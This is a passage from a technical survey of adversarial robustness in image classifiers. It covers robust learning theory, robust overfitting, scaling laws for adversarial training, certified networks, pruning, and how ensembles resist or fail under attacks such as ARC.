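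For other classes, D can be much larger than the ordinary VC dimension. Cullina and colleagues consider classifiers on a grid of whole-number points, each of which labels a single point positive and all others negative. The ordinary VC dimension is 1, since no classifier labels two points positive. Suppose the adversary can move each coordinate by up to 1, and there are two negative examples, at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). A classifier whose positive point is (0, 1) fails on only the first example. Moving the positive point to (1, 0), (0, 0) or (1, 1) makes the classifier fail on only the second, both or neither, respectively. The same construction in d dimensions shows that D is at least d.

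Ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, a classical result that *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) reviews. The grid example shows that robust uniform convergence can need far more. In *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser (2023) argues for going beyond both empirical risk minimisation and uniform convergence. Proofs from 2026 show that robust learning can match the distribution-free rates of ordinary learning.

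*Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) shows that on the order of (k · log k · d_VC + log(1/δ))/η² examples are enough if each input has at most k altered versions. The learner plays a repeated game against the adversary. In each round, the adversary puts more weight on the altered versions that cause mistakes, and the learner fits an ordinary classifier to the reweighted data. The final predictor is an ensemble that draws one of these classifiers at random. With k = 10, the factor k · log k is about 23. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, k is roughly 10^3780, so the bound is too large to be useful.

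### Why these bounds fail for large networks

A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between training and test robust error for every classifier in a class. A class of large enough networks includes some that act as lookup tables, robustly memorising well-separated training images but doing no better than chance on new ones, so no valid uniform bound for that class can be small.

The formula for Rademacher complexity gives the same result. If the class can produce every pattern of robust successes and failures on the training set, R̃ for the count of errors is 1/2, so the term 2R̃ is 1 and the bound allows a robust error of 100%. Bounds based on VC dimension have the same problem, since a network with millions of parameters can have a VC dimension far above 50,000. Limits on the size of the weights can exclude the lookup tables, and Yin and colleagues note that bounds based on such limits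 can follow experimental trends for ordinary training when scaled by the classifier's margin.

### Robust overfitting

All these results ignore the course of training, which turns out to matter a great deal. In ordinary deep learning, test error usually keeps falling even after a network fits its training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. After a certain point, further training keeps reducing the robust loss on the training set but increases it on test data. They called this robust overfitting. The table gives robust test error under ℓ∞ attacks at the best moment of training and at the end:

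| Dataset | ε | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust error was lowest shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, the step size of the weight updates. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting and never reached as low an error. Overfitting was weaker on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks, where robust error rose from 28.4% to 31.1%.

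Most of the apparent progress in training methods since 2017 disappears when plain PGD training uses early stopping, which saves the network as it was at its best point in training. TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, and plain PGD training with early stopping reached 43.2%. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. They chose the stopping point using the test images, which makes the lowest errors slightly optimistic, but the published TRADES result had the same advantage.

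Penalties on the weights did no better than early stopping, and neither did cutout or mixup, two ways of altering the training images. Early stopping gains eight percentage points on CIFAR-10 without new images, so the number of examples cannot be the whole explanation for poor robust accuracy. The result also counts against RERM as a goal for large networks, because networks that come closer to minimising robust training loss do worse on new images.

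### What unlabelled data can replace

In Rice and colleagues' experiments, only semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled images, gave better robust accuracy than early stopping alone. It did so at some points in training, but test performance fluctuated wildly even after training had converged. They also cite three 2019 papers, including one by Carmon and colleagues, in which unlabelled data improved robust generalisation.

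The extra examples that robust learning requires may not need labels. In the Gaussian model, they serve to estimate θ more precisely, and guessed labels are good enough for that. With d = 3,072 and σ = 4, a classifier trained on one labelled example has a standard accuracy above 99.9%, so it can label seven more examples itself, almost certainly without a mistake. Averaging all eight then gives 99% robust accuracy at ε = 1/2, compared with 2% for the labelled example alone.

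Unlabelled examples can therefore replace labelled ones if they come from the same distribution and a standard classifier is already accurate. The Gaussian model satisfies both conditions by construction. For photographs, researchers still have to find suitable images or, as in later scaling studies, generate synthetic ones.

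## What larger networks gain in adversarial training

The theorems don't establish how large a robust image classifier has to be, so that has to be determined experimentally. Adversarial training works better in larger networks, but the gains shrink as the networks grow and depend heavily on the training data and method.

### Networks too small to train

Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny convolutional network for MNIST, with two filters in its first layer, four in its second and a hidden layer of 64 units. They kept doubling all three numbers. Each doubling quadruples the number of weights entering the hidden layer, from about 12,500 to 200,000 after two doublings and 3.2 million after four.

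Even small networks learned to classify digits when trained on unaltered images. When trained against PGD with ε = 0.3 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), the small networks gave every image the same label. That label is right for about one digit in ten, which explains the robust accuracy of about 10% that Bubeck and Sellke noted for networks with fewer than 200,000 parameters.

The collapse follows from the training objective. A network that assigns a probability of 10% to every digit has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or 2.3, and no perturbation can raise it. The loss under attack is higher, at 4.6, for a network that classifies clean digits well but gives the correct digit a probability of only 1% when the image is perturbed. If a network is too small to resist the adversary, it can therefore lower its loss by giving the same output for every image.

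For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard ResNet with a version whose layers were ten times wider, which means roughly a hundred times as many weights. Both trained against PGD at ε = 8/255:

| | Original ResNet | Ten times wider |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy under PGD | 43.7% | 45.8% |
| Loss on perturbed training images | 1.11 | 0.022 |

The wider network fitted the perturbed training images about fifty times better by this measure, but its robust accuracy on new images rose by two percentage points. Robust overfitting may have hidden part of the gain, since nobody knew in 2017 to stop training early. Even so, underfitting was clearly not the main reason for the original network's poor robust accuracy.

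Greater width also raised accuracy under PGD slightly without adversarial training, from 0.8% to 3.5%. Larger networks were also harder to fool with perturbations computed on a different network.

### Model size under a fixed recipe

Robust networks on public leaderboards usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much size contributes. A few research groups have submitted the same training recipe at several sizes. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from RobustBench and for ImageNet at ε = 4/255 from Croce and colleagues' collection of downloadable models. The parameter counts are approximate.

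| Dataset and networks | Parameters (millions) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 million synthetic images | 11 / 36 / 267 / 414 | 56.7 / 60.7 / 64.2 / 64.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 million synthetic images | 11 / 36 / 267 | 58.5 / 63.4 / 66.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNets | 12 / 26 / 69 | 25.3 / 35.0 / 38.1 |
| ImageNet, XCiT transformers | 26 / 46 / 104 | 41.8 / 45.2 / 47.6 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt | 29 / 50 / 89 / 198 | 49.5 / 52.4 / 56.1 / 57.7 |

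Robust accuracy rises with size in every row. On CIFAR-10, going from 36 to 267 million parameters adds only about three points, and the next 150 million add less than half a point. The ImageNet networks gain more from each doubling, possibly because ImageNet has more classes and far more real images.

Better training data can outweigh size. In 2023 a WideResNet-28-10, the 36-million-parameter network in the table, reached 67.3% after training on 20 million images from a newer generator, beating the 267-million-parameter network trained on 100 million older synthetic images. (WideResNets are ResNets with wide layers. The first number in the name is the depth, and the second is a multiplier for the width.)

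### How much robustness compute buys

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, studied size more systematically. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, which took more than ten thousand GPU hours. The networks were WideResNets of four sizes, from 36 to 266 million parameters. The other settings also varied:

- the loss, either standard adversarial training or TRADES
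- the number of attack steps during training, from one to ten
- the activation function, ReLU or the smoother GELU
- the schedule, either 100 passes over the data or 400 with averaging of the weights over time
- the data, with or without a million synthetic images

They sorted the runs into 19 bins by training compute, took the most robust network in each bin and fitted a power law:

robust accuracy = 50.86 × (compute)^0.01

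Under this law, ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by 1.023, raising 60% to 61.4%. Getting from 60% to 71% would take about 20 million times the compute. The exponent has only one significant digit, so this factor is very uncertain, but even an exponent of 0.015 gives a factor of 75,000.

Other researchers had already reached 71% by then, using 50 million synthetic images and far less than 75,000 times the compute. The power law therefore describes what compute achieves within a fairly narrow set of training recipes, and it is little help in predicting what better data can do. The fit was also loose (R² = 0.76), and Debenedetti and colleagues could not reproduce one of the published results they built on. Their version of that network reached only 59.92% robust accuracy, compared with the reported 63.58%.

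In a regression model trained to predict a network's robust accuracy from its settings, the most useful predictors were synthetic data, the loss and the number of parameters. The choice of loss and the averaging of weights made a large difference when there was no synthetic data. Adding synthetic data made these choices matter less and model size matter more. This makes sense if a large network trained on 50,000 images mostly uses its extra capacity to memorise them.

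### A scaling law with a ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied the amount and quality of the data much more widely. They made 238 training runs with WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters. For the runs behind the scaling laws, they generated 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images and trained on each one essentially once. They used seven versions of the image generators to get seven levels of quality, measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images that is zero for a perfect generator.

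One of their fitted laws for the loss under attack is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to limited size and the second is the loss due to limited data. E is what would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Poorer images change B and E, so a bad generator limits robustness however many images it produces.

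Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the law to 40 runs on their best synthetic images, then used three other generators to estimate the effect of image quality. The law accurately predicted the loss on images from two generators not used in the fit.

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6 × N × D for language models, partly because the attack makes each training step take about nine times as much compute and partly because a convolutional network uses each weight many times per image. For a fixed amount of compute, a larger network must train on fewer images. Under the scaling law, network size (N) and the number of images (D) should grow at nearly the same rate, N as compute^0.48 and D as compute^0.52. With ten times the compute, the network should be three times as large and train on 3.3 times as many images. For the worst generator, a simpler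 version of the analysis gave N a much larger exponent, 0.73, because additional bad images help little.

In the law of robustness, the number of parameters also grows in proportion to the number of examples. But ordinary language models follow nearly the same rule for dividing compute between parameters and training data, so the agreement is not evidence that robustness in particular needs the parameters.

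Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous record holder, a network with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%, was too large for the compute used to train it. With the same compute, they trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%. A network half the recommended size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same predicted loss, and it takes less compute to run.

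They then used more compute to train a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples, which set a record of 73.71%. They do not list the network's parameter count, but their 70-layer and 82-layer networks of the same width have 267 and 316 million parameters, which implies about 365 million for 94 layers.

The fitted law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited compute. Getting close would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best GPUs available in 2024. The exact figure deserves little trust, because the largest run used to fit the laws took only about 2.5 × 10^20 operations. The estimate therefore extrapolates over more than nine orders of magnitude, from one type of network and one training method. It still supports the conclusion that enlarging today's networks will not bring them anywhere near 90% with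 a practical amount of compute.

### Images that also fool people

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that robust accuracy has a ceiling because some attacked images no longer show the object that their label names. They asked three members of their own team to classify the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. On average, the three classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Their accuracy on the same images before the attack was about 25 percentage points higher.

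If people classified all the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is very close to the predicted ceiling, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The figure comes from three people and attacks on one network. The perturbations were also not optimised to fool people, so 90.46% is not a human robust accuracy in the sense used for networks. An attack aimed at people would presumably lower it.

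Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid, based on answers from the three people and GPT-4. An image counted as valid if two of these four gave the right label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice. In these images, the attack had in effect changed the subject into a different animal or vehicle. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

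About 7% of the test images now seem to have perturbations within ε = 8/255 that change their true label, which RobustBench assumes cannot happen. This is consistent with the wide gaps between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes, since an altered frog can look like a bird without being close to any bird in the dataset. A larger network cannot fix these cases, and a network that kept the original label on all of them would classify the altered images differently from people.

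More than 20 points still separate the network from 100% on the valid images, so invalid images explain only part of the shortfall.

### More data or more capacity

Certified networks allow a cleaner test, because their robust accuracy does not depend on the strength of an attack. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert used certified networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. No ℓ2 perturbation of length ε can change such a network's prediction if the top score leads every other score by more than √2 · ε. They used ε = 36/255, which requires a margin of about 0.2.

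Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training subset added about five percentage points of certified accuracy, with smaller subsets repeated more often to keep the compute equal. Adding compute without adding data helped much less. Results on MNIST and CIFAR-100 fit the same S-shaped curve, which starts at chance, climbs steadily and flattens as it approaches 100%.

To check whether the networks were too small, Prach and Lampert tried to make them overfit. They removed the random alterations of the training images, demanded a larger margin and trained for 3,000 passes. A fully connected network then achieved almost perfect certified accuracy on the training set, even for perturbations of length 1, seven times the usual ε, but its certified accuracy on test images remained poor. They conclude that capacity "is not the current bottleneck", but expect larger networks to help once there is far more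 data. That expectation fits Debenedetti and colleagues' finding that size matters more with synthetic images.

Prach and Lampert also prove that a shortage of data can by itself prevent robust learning, however long the learning method runs. Their construction resembles Nakkiran's exponential example, in which the label is an arbitrary function of random bits and one fragile coordinate reveals it. For 50,000 training examples, the construction needs only 23 dimensions. The 22 random bits have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. A robust classifier has to guess on the rest, so no learning method averages 51% robust accuracy.

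CIFAR-10 shows a milder form of the same pattern. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. After they removed the 512 directions with the most variation, only 2% of the variance remained, yet an ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly. A robust network can't rely on such faint signals, because a small perturbation erases them. The 16 strongest directions, which survive such perturbations better, contain 72% of the variance. Certified networks could fit the training set robustly from these alone, with 97% certified accuracy, but these directions generalise poorly, and an ordinary network that used them classified only 43% of new images correctly.

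### Where the parameter count misleads

Networks with the same architecture and size can differ widely in robustness. Croce and colleagues list robust accuracies of 38.3%, 55.9% and 56.2% for three adversarially trained ImageNet versions of Swin-B, a transformer with about 88 million parameters. The 17.9-point difference between the lowest and highest is more than twice the gain from enlarging a ConvNeXt sevenfold.

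Differences in training also make it harder to compare architectures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares four robust ImageNet networks, but the ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule and with weaker augmentation than the three newer designs. In a simple plot of robustness against size, some of the benefit of the newer networks' longer training would look like an effect of size.

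A larger network may need a stronger attack during training to outperform a smaller one. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) used a one-step attack to train XCiT transformers of three sizes, and the largest did worse than the middle one under the first attack in AutoAttack. After training with a two-step attack, the largest reached 47.6% robust accuracy, compared with 45.2% for the middle one. One plausible reason is that a larger network overfits more easily to the narrow range of perturbations that a one-step attack produces, as Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks did.

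Robustness also depends on where the parameters are. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, found that reducing the capacity of a WideResNet's last stage can make it more robust. A WideResNet has three stages, each twice as wide as the one before, so the last contains about three quarters of the weights if the stages are equally deep. Their redesigned network, trained with additional images, reached 61.56% on RobustBench, or 62.54% with averaged weights. An older WideResNet-28-10 that also used additional images has 59.53%, although the training methods differ too.

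Smaller changes can also matter. Vision transformers usually begin by cutting the image into square patches and processing each patch in a single step. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* replaced this step with a few convolutional layers, which made the networks more robust, especially to types of perturbation not used in training.

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) separates robust accuracy into two parts: accuracy on unaltered images and perturbation stability, the share of images on which an attack does not change the prediction. With the same training settings, wider networks were more accurate on unaltered images but less stable. For example, a network that classifies 85 of 100 images correctly and loses 30 of them to an attack would be left with 55, while a wider network that gets 88 right and loses 34 would be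 left with 54. The paper's remedy is to penalise changes in the output more heavily in wider networks. A comparison that keeps this penalty fixed can therefore make width look less useful than it is.

### Representing a robust classifier and finding one

Mądry and colleagues' small MNIST networks may have failed to become robust because no robust network of that size exists, or because training didn't find one. Pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, can distinguish between these explanations. If a large network stays robust after losing most of its weights, the remaining weights are enough to represent a robust classifier.

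Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) combined adversarial training with gradual pruning in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* and obtained small networks that were both accurate and robust. Small networks trained from scratch were neither, even when they started from the same initial weights as the large network. So at least some of the capacity is needed only during training.

HYDRA, a 2020 method, chooses which weights to remove by minimising the adversarial training loss, whereas simpler methods remove the smallest weights. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-28-10 pruned with HYDRA at 57.14% robust accuracy, compared with 59.53% for the unpruned network of the same design trained with additional unlabelled images. Pruning reduces robustness here, but by far less than one would expect if every weight were essential. A ResNet-18 pruned by another method does much worse, at 40.41%.

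These results can be consistent with Kim and colleagues' lower bound, which concerns the width of the first hidden layer, because a pruned network can keep wide layers while losing most of the connections between them. The law of robustness depends instead on the number of nonzero weights, apart from a logarithmic factor. A heavily pruned robust network is therefore harder to reconcile with that law than with the width bound, although neither gives a useful minimum for CIFAR-10.

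Better training has also shown that older networks could have been much more robust without more parameters. A ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters now reaches 58.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The WideResNet-34-10 released by Mądry and colleagues has about four times as many parameters but reaches only 44.04%.

### The most robust single networks

Bartoldson and colleagues' network led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table in April 2026 with 73.71%. The 75.28% that Bunzel reported for the most robust model is for the same network with an added operation called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. MeanSparse appeared to gain 1.6 points under standard AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it reduced the result to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's.

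On ImageNet, the models that Croce and colleagues distribute reach at most 59.68% robust accuracy, for a Swin-L with about 200 million parameters. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained ViT-g, a vision transformer with one billion parameters, using more than a billion captioned images from the web. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 and 83.9% on unaltered images.

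Training at this scale was feasible because most of it used small images and a one-step attack. A short final phase used full-size images and a three-step attack. In a test on a smaller transformer, shrinking the images in the first phase cut the computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two percentage points.

Wang and colleagues increased the network and the dataset together, so the 11-point gain over the previous record cannot be credited to network size alone. Their ViT-H, with about 630 million parameters, reached 69.8% on the same data. Their largest network, about 60% larger, scored only 1.2 points higher.

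In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a slightly higher 71.54%, which they attribute to both synthetic images and larger models. Wang and colleagues tested on 5,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the two results are practically the same.

### Size without adversarial training

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models trained in the ordinary way against six kinds of image alteration, including random noise, masks, pasted objects and changes of style. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the success rate of these alterations by about 13% on average, and a tenfold increase in data reduced it by about 3%. Most of the alterations were not optimised against the model, so the results are closer to a measure of noise resistance than of robust accuracy.

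The same paper cites work on language models in which larger models were not consistently more robust to adversarial inputs, although their ordinary accuracy does improve with size. Size alone gives image classifiers almost no robustness to a real attack. An ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10, with 36 million parameters, classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0.0% on RobustBench.

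## When a combination resists a perturbation that fools its members

An ensemble can classify an input robustly even if an adversary can fool each of its members on that input. The adversary has to submit a single altered input, and a perturbation that fools one member may not fool the others.

### Vulnerable sets

A member's vulnerable set at an input contains the points of the perturbation set that the member misclassifies. Suppose that three members all label the unaltered input correctly but that each has a vulnerable set with at least one point in it. Each member alone then counts as a robust failure on this input. The result for the ensemble depends on how the three sets overlap:

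| Overlap | Most members fooled at once | Majority vote | Error probability of a uniform random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | always right | 1/3 |
| Two sets share a point | 2 | fails there | 2/3 |
| All three share a point | 3 | fails there | 1 |

If no perturbation fools more than one of the three members, at least two always give the correct label, so the majority vote is correct for every allowed perturbation. But if some perturbation fools two members at once, the adversary can use it, and the correct label loses its majority.

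*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* records which members a perturbation fools as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each fooled member. Perturbations with the same list are equally useful to an adversary attacking an ensemble that votes or picks a member at random. With three members, there are therefore at most eight kinds of perturbation, however complicated the networks are.

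Voting can also reduce robustness. Suppose the same perturbation fools members 1 and 2 at one input, members 2 and 3 at a second, and members 1 and 3 at a third. If each member is robust at the input where only the other two are fooled, each fails on two of the three inputs, while the majority vote fails on all three.

### Averages and confidence

The result of averaging depends on the members' confidence as well as their vulnerable sets. An adversary can defeat the average by fooling a single member, even if no two vulnerable sets overlap, as in the earlier example where three members gave the correct label probabilities of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.6. Averaging can also succeed where the vote fails. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9, two of the three members are wrong, but the average is 0.6.

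If every member gives the correct label the highest score on an input, so does their average. A perturbation that fools the average must therefore fool at least one member. The average can still have a higher robust error than any member, as shown earlier. Suppose the adversary can fool each of two members on 10% of inputs, and the two sets of inputs don't overlap. If the errors are confident enough, the average fails on both sets, for a robust error of 20%. Choosing between the members at random fails half the time on those inputs, for a robust error of 10%.

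### A game between weights and perturbations

The members of an ensemble can have different weights in the vote. Choosing the weights can be treated as a game between a defender, who sets them, and an adversary, who picks a training example, a perturbation and a wrong label. The defender's payoff is the margin, the total weight of the members that give the correct label minus the total weight of those that give the chosen wrong one. The weighted vote returns the label with the most weight, so it is right on every perturbed training example exactly when the smallest margin is positive.

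In the three-member example without overlap, with two labels and equal weights, the smallest margin is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If the adversary commits first and picks at random among three perturbations, one from each vulnerable set, every member is right on two of the three, so the average margin is 1/3 whatever the weights. Neither side can therefore do better than 1/3.

If members 2 and 3 share a vulnerable point and member 1 shares none with either, equal weights let the adversary fool two thirds of the weight. Giving member 1 half the weight reduces this to one half. No weighting does better, because the adversary can fool either member 1 or the other two, whichever has more weight. The best possible margin is therefore zero.

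### Margin boosting

Boosting builds an ensemble one member at a time, with each new member concentrating on the mistakes of the earlier ones. (Bagging, by contrast, trains the members independently on random samples of the data.) Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, use it to find the weighting Q with the largest possible worst-case margin:

max over Q of min over (x, y), y′ ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ Q(h(x + δ) = y) − Q(h(x + δ) = y′) ]

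Here Q(…) is the total weight of the members h for which the statement in brackets is true, and (x, y) ranges over the training set.

The members come from a base class, such as all networks of a given size. Zhang and colleagues prove that margin boosting reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training set exactly when the base class meets one condition. For every probability distribution over training examples, perturbations and wrong labels, the class must contain a classifier h with

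P( h(x + δ) = y ) ≥ P( h(x + δ) = y′ ) + τ

for some fixed τ > 0. With two labels, this means that some classifier must be right slightly more than half the time, however the adversary distributes its perturbations.

The proof uses the minimax theorem, which applies when the base class and the perturbation set are compact. It makes no difference whether the classifier or the perturbation is chosen first, as long as both choices may be randomised. So if for every distribution over perturbations some base classifier has an average margin of at least τ, then some weighting of the base classifiers has a margin of at least τ against every perturbation.

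Zhang and colleagues call their framework optimal because no other boosting method can guarantee full robust training accuracy under a weaker condition. This follows almost directly, since the condition is equivalent to the existence of a suitable ensemble. The condition cannot hold if the perturbation sets of two examples with different labels overlap. The result covers only training examples, so it does not guarantee robustness on new inputs.

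The idealised algorithm is a repeated game like the one in Attias and colleagues' method, except that it ends in a vote instead of a random choice:

1. Give every combination of training example, perturbation and wrong label the same weight.
2. Add the classifier from the base class that has the highest average margin under these weights.
3. Multiply a combination's weight by e^η if the new classifier gives the chosen wrong label, and by e^(−η) if it gives the correct one.
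4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then return an equal vote of all the classifiers added.

With the three non-overlapping members, one perturbation for each, and η = 0.25, all three members are equally good at first, so the algorithm can add any of them, say member 1. The weight on the perturbation that fools member 1 rises from 33% to 45%, and the other two weights fall to 27% each. Members 2 and 3 now do better than member 1, so the algorithm adds one of them, say member 2. The weights are then 38%, 38% and 23%, so it adds member 3 next. The result is the equal vote, with a margin of 1/3.

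The smallest margin after T rounds is within a constant times 1/√T of the best possible, but the constant is very large for images. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the constant is about 25,000, so the theorem cannot guarantee a positive margin until about 650 million rounds.

Zhang and colleagues' practical version combines five networks, trained one after another. It cannot keep a weight for every perturbation, so it uses PGD to find one perturbation per image that attacks the average score of all the networks so far, including the one in training. It also replaces the margin with a smooth loss that raises the correct label's score and lowers those of the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 51.9% for one ResNet-18 to 54.4% for an average of five.

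### A stricter condition on the members

*A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale, 2021) had already proposed a boosting method for robustness. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method chooses each new network to reduce the worst-case loss of the whole average. Its guarantee also requires some robustness from individual members. With two labels, for every weighting of the training examples, some member must correctly classify examples carrying more than half of the total weight under every allowed perturbation.

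Zhang and colleagues use a single training point to show that Abernethy and colleagues' condition is stricter than necessary. The point lies at 0 on a line, has a positive label, and can be moved by up to 1 by the adversary. Each classifier in the base class is wrong on one interval of length 0.1 between −1 and 1, and right everywhere else. The adversary can fool each classifier by moving the point into its interval, so the condition fails.

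The margin-boosting condition holds. The range divides into 20 intervals of length 0.1, and however the adversary distributes its perturbations, at least one interval contains no more than a tenth of them. The classifier that is wrong only on that interval is therefore right at least 90% of the time. Any three classifiers whose intervals don't overlap are enough for a perfectly robust majority vote.

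In practice, the two methods gained similar amounts. Zhang and colleagues ran Abernethy and colleagues' method with equal weights, starting each network from the previous one's parameters, and its robust accuracy rose from 51.0% to 53.3%. Margin boosting finished 1.1 points higher, but its first network was 0.9 points ahead. Most of the difference therefore comes from the new loss, which also improves single networks, rather than from how the members combine. Margin boosting had a clearer advantage on unaltered images, with 86.2% accuracy compared with 82.8%.

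### Choosing a member at random

The weights can also serve as probabilities for choosing one member at random for each prediction, a mixed strategy in game theory. The probability of error is then the total weight of the members that the perturbation fools. If no perturbation fools members with more than a third of the weight, a weighted vote is always right, while the random choice is wrong up to a third of the time. If the worst perturbation fools members with 60% of the weight, the vote fails, but the random choice is still right 40% of the time.

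A majority vote fails on an input only if some perturbation fools members holding at least half the weight, in which case the random choice is wrong at least half the time. The vote's robust error is therefore at most twice that of the random choice. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) uses a similar idea to remove the randomness from a classifier, making the random draws in advance and taking a majority vote over the resulting fixed classifiers. The number of draws needed grows only logarithmically with the number of options the adversary has.

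Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argued that randomised classifiers have an advantage over every deterministic one. They studied an adversary who incurs a small penalty for altering inputs and so attacks only those near the decision boundary. The defender's best reply is to relabel the region just across the boundary, where the altered inputs land. This moves the boundary and makes a different attack optimal, so the two sides never settle on a pair of fixed strategies. They proved that mixing the original classifier with this reply, in suitable proportions, gives a lower penalised risk than the original classifier alone.

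Their illustration has eight inputs that an adversary can attack successfully. Adversarial training prevents five of these attacks but makes four new ones possible, leaving seven. With a 50:50 mixture, two of the original attacks still always succeed, the other six succeed half the time, and three new ones also succeed half the time. The expected number of successful attacks is therefore 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

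To apply the theorem, Pinot and colleagues combined two networks. They gave the first ordinary adversarial training and trained the second normally on perturbed images that fooled the first, so the second learned no resistance to attacks on itself. The ensemble used the first network 80% of the time and the second 20%. On CIFAR-10, they reported 55% robust accuracy at ε = 0.031, compared with 42% for the first network alone.

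### Why the early tests overstated robustness

The reported gain disappeared under better attacks. Zhang and colleagues retested the method with a nine-layer network. Perturbations aimed only at the robust member left the ensemble with 54.6% accuracy, while Pinot and colleagues' attack on the whole ensemble left it with 60.7%. Because the whole-ensemble attack used more information but lowered accuracy less, it was probably faulty. It averaged the members' raw scores, which the ensemble never combines. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead, accuracy fell to 37.4%, below the 45.1% of a single adversarially trained network.

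*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* identifies a deeper problem with attacks that follow the gradient of the average loss. Suppose an adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 1 attacks an ensemble of two linear members, one of which fails when the input moves more than 0.9 to the right and the other when it moves more than 0.9 upwards. The average gradient points diagonally, so a step of length 1 along it moves the input only 0.71 in each direction and fools neither member. A step straight to the right would fool one of them and halve the ensemble's accuracy on this input. If the two members' gradients point in opposite directions, they can cancel, and the attack may not move the input at all.

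The paper's own attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each member, it estimates the direction of the nearest decision boundary and adds a step in that direction, keeping the step only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. When all members are binary linear classifiers that classify the unaltered input correctly, ARC finds a harmful perturbation whenever one exists.

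The paper trained pairs of networks by Pinot and colleagues' method and measured robust accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet):

| Dataset and network | Single robust network, PGD | Random pair, average-loss PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
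| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The pair was less robust than the single network in every case. Ten random restarts did not help the average-loss attack, which left the ResNet-20 pair with 62.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In tests with ARC that varied the probability of choosing each network, the best policy was always to choose the robust one.

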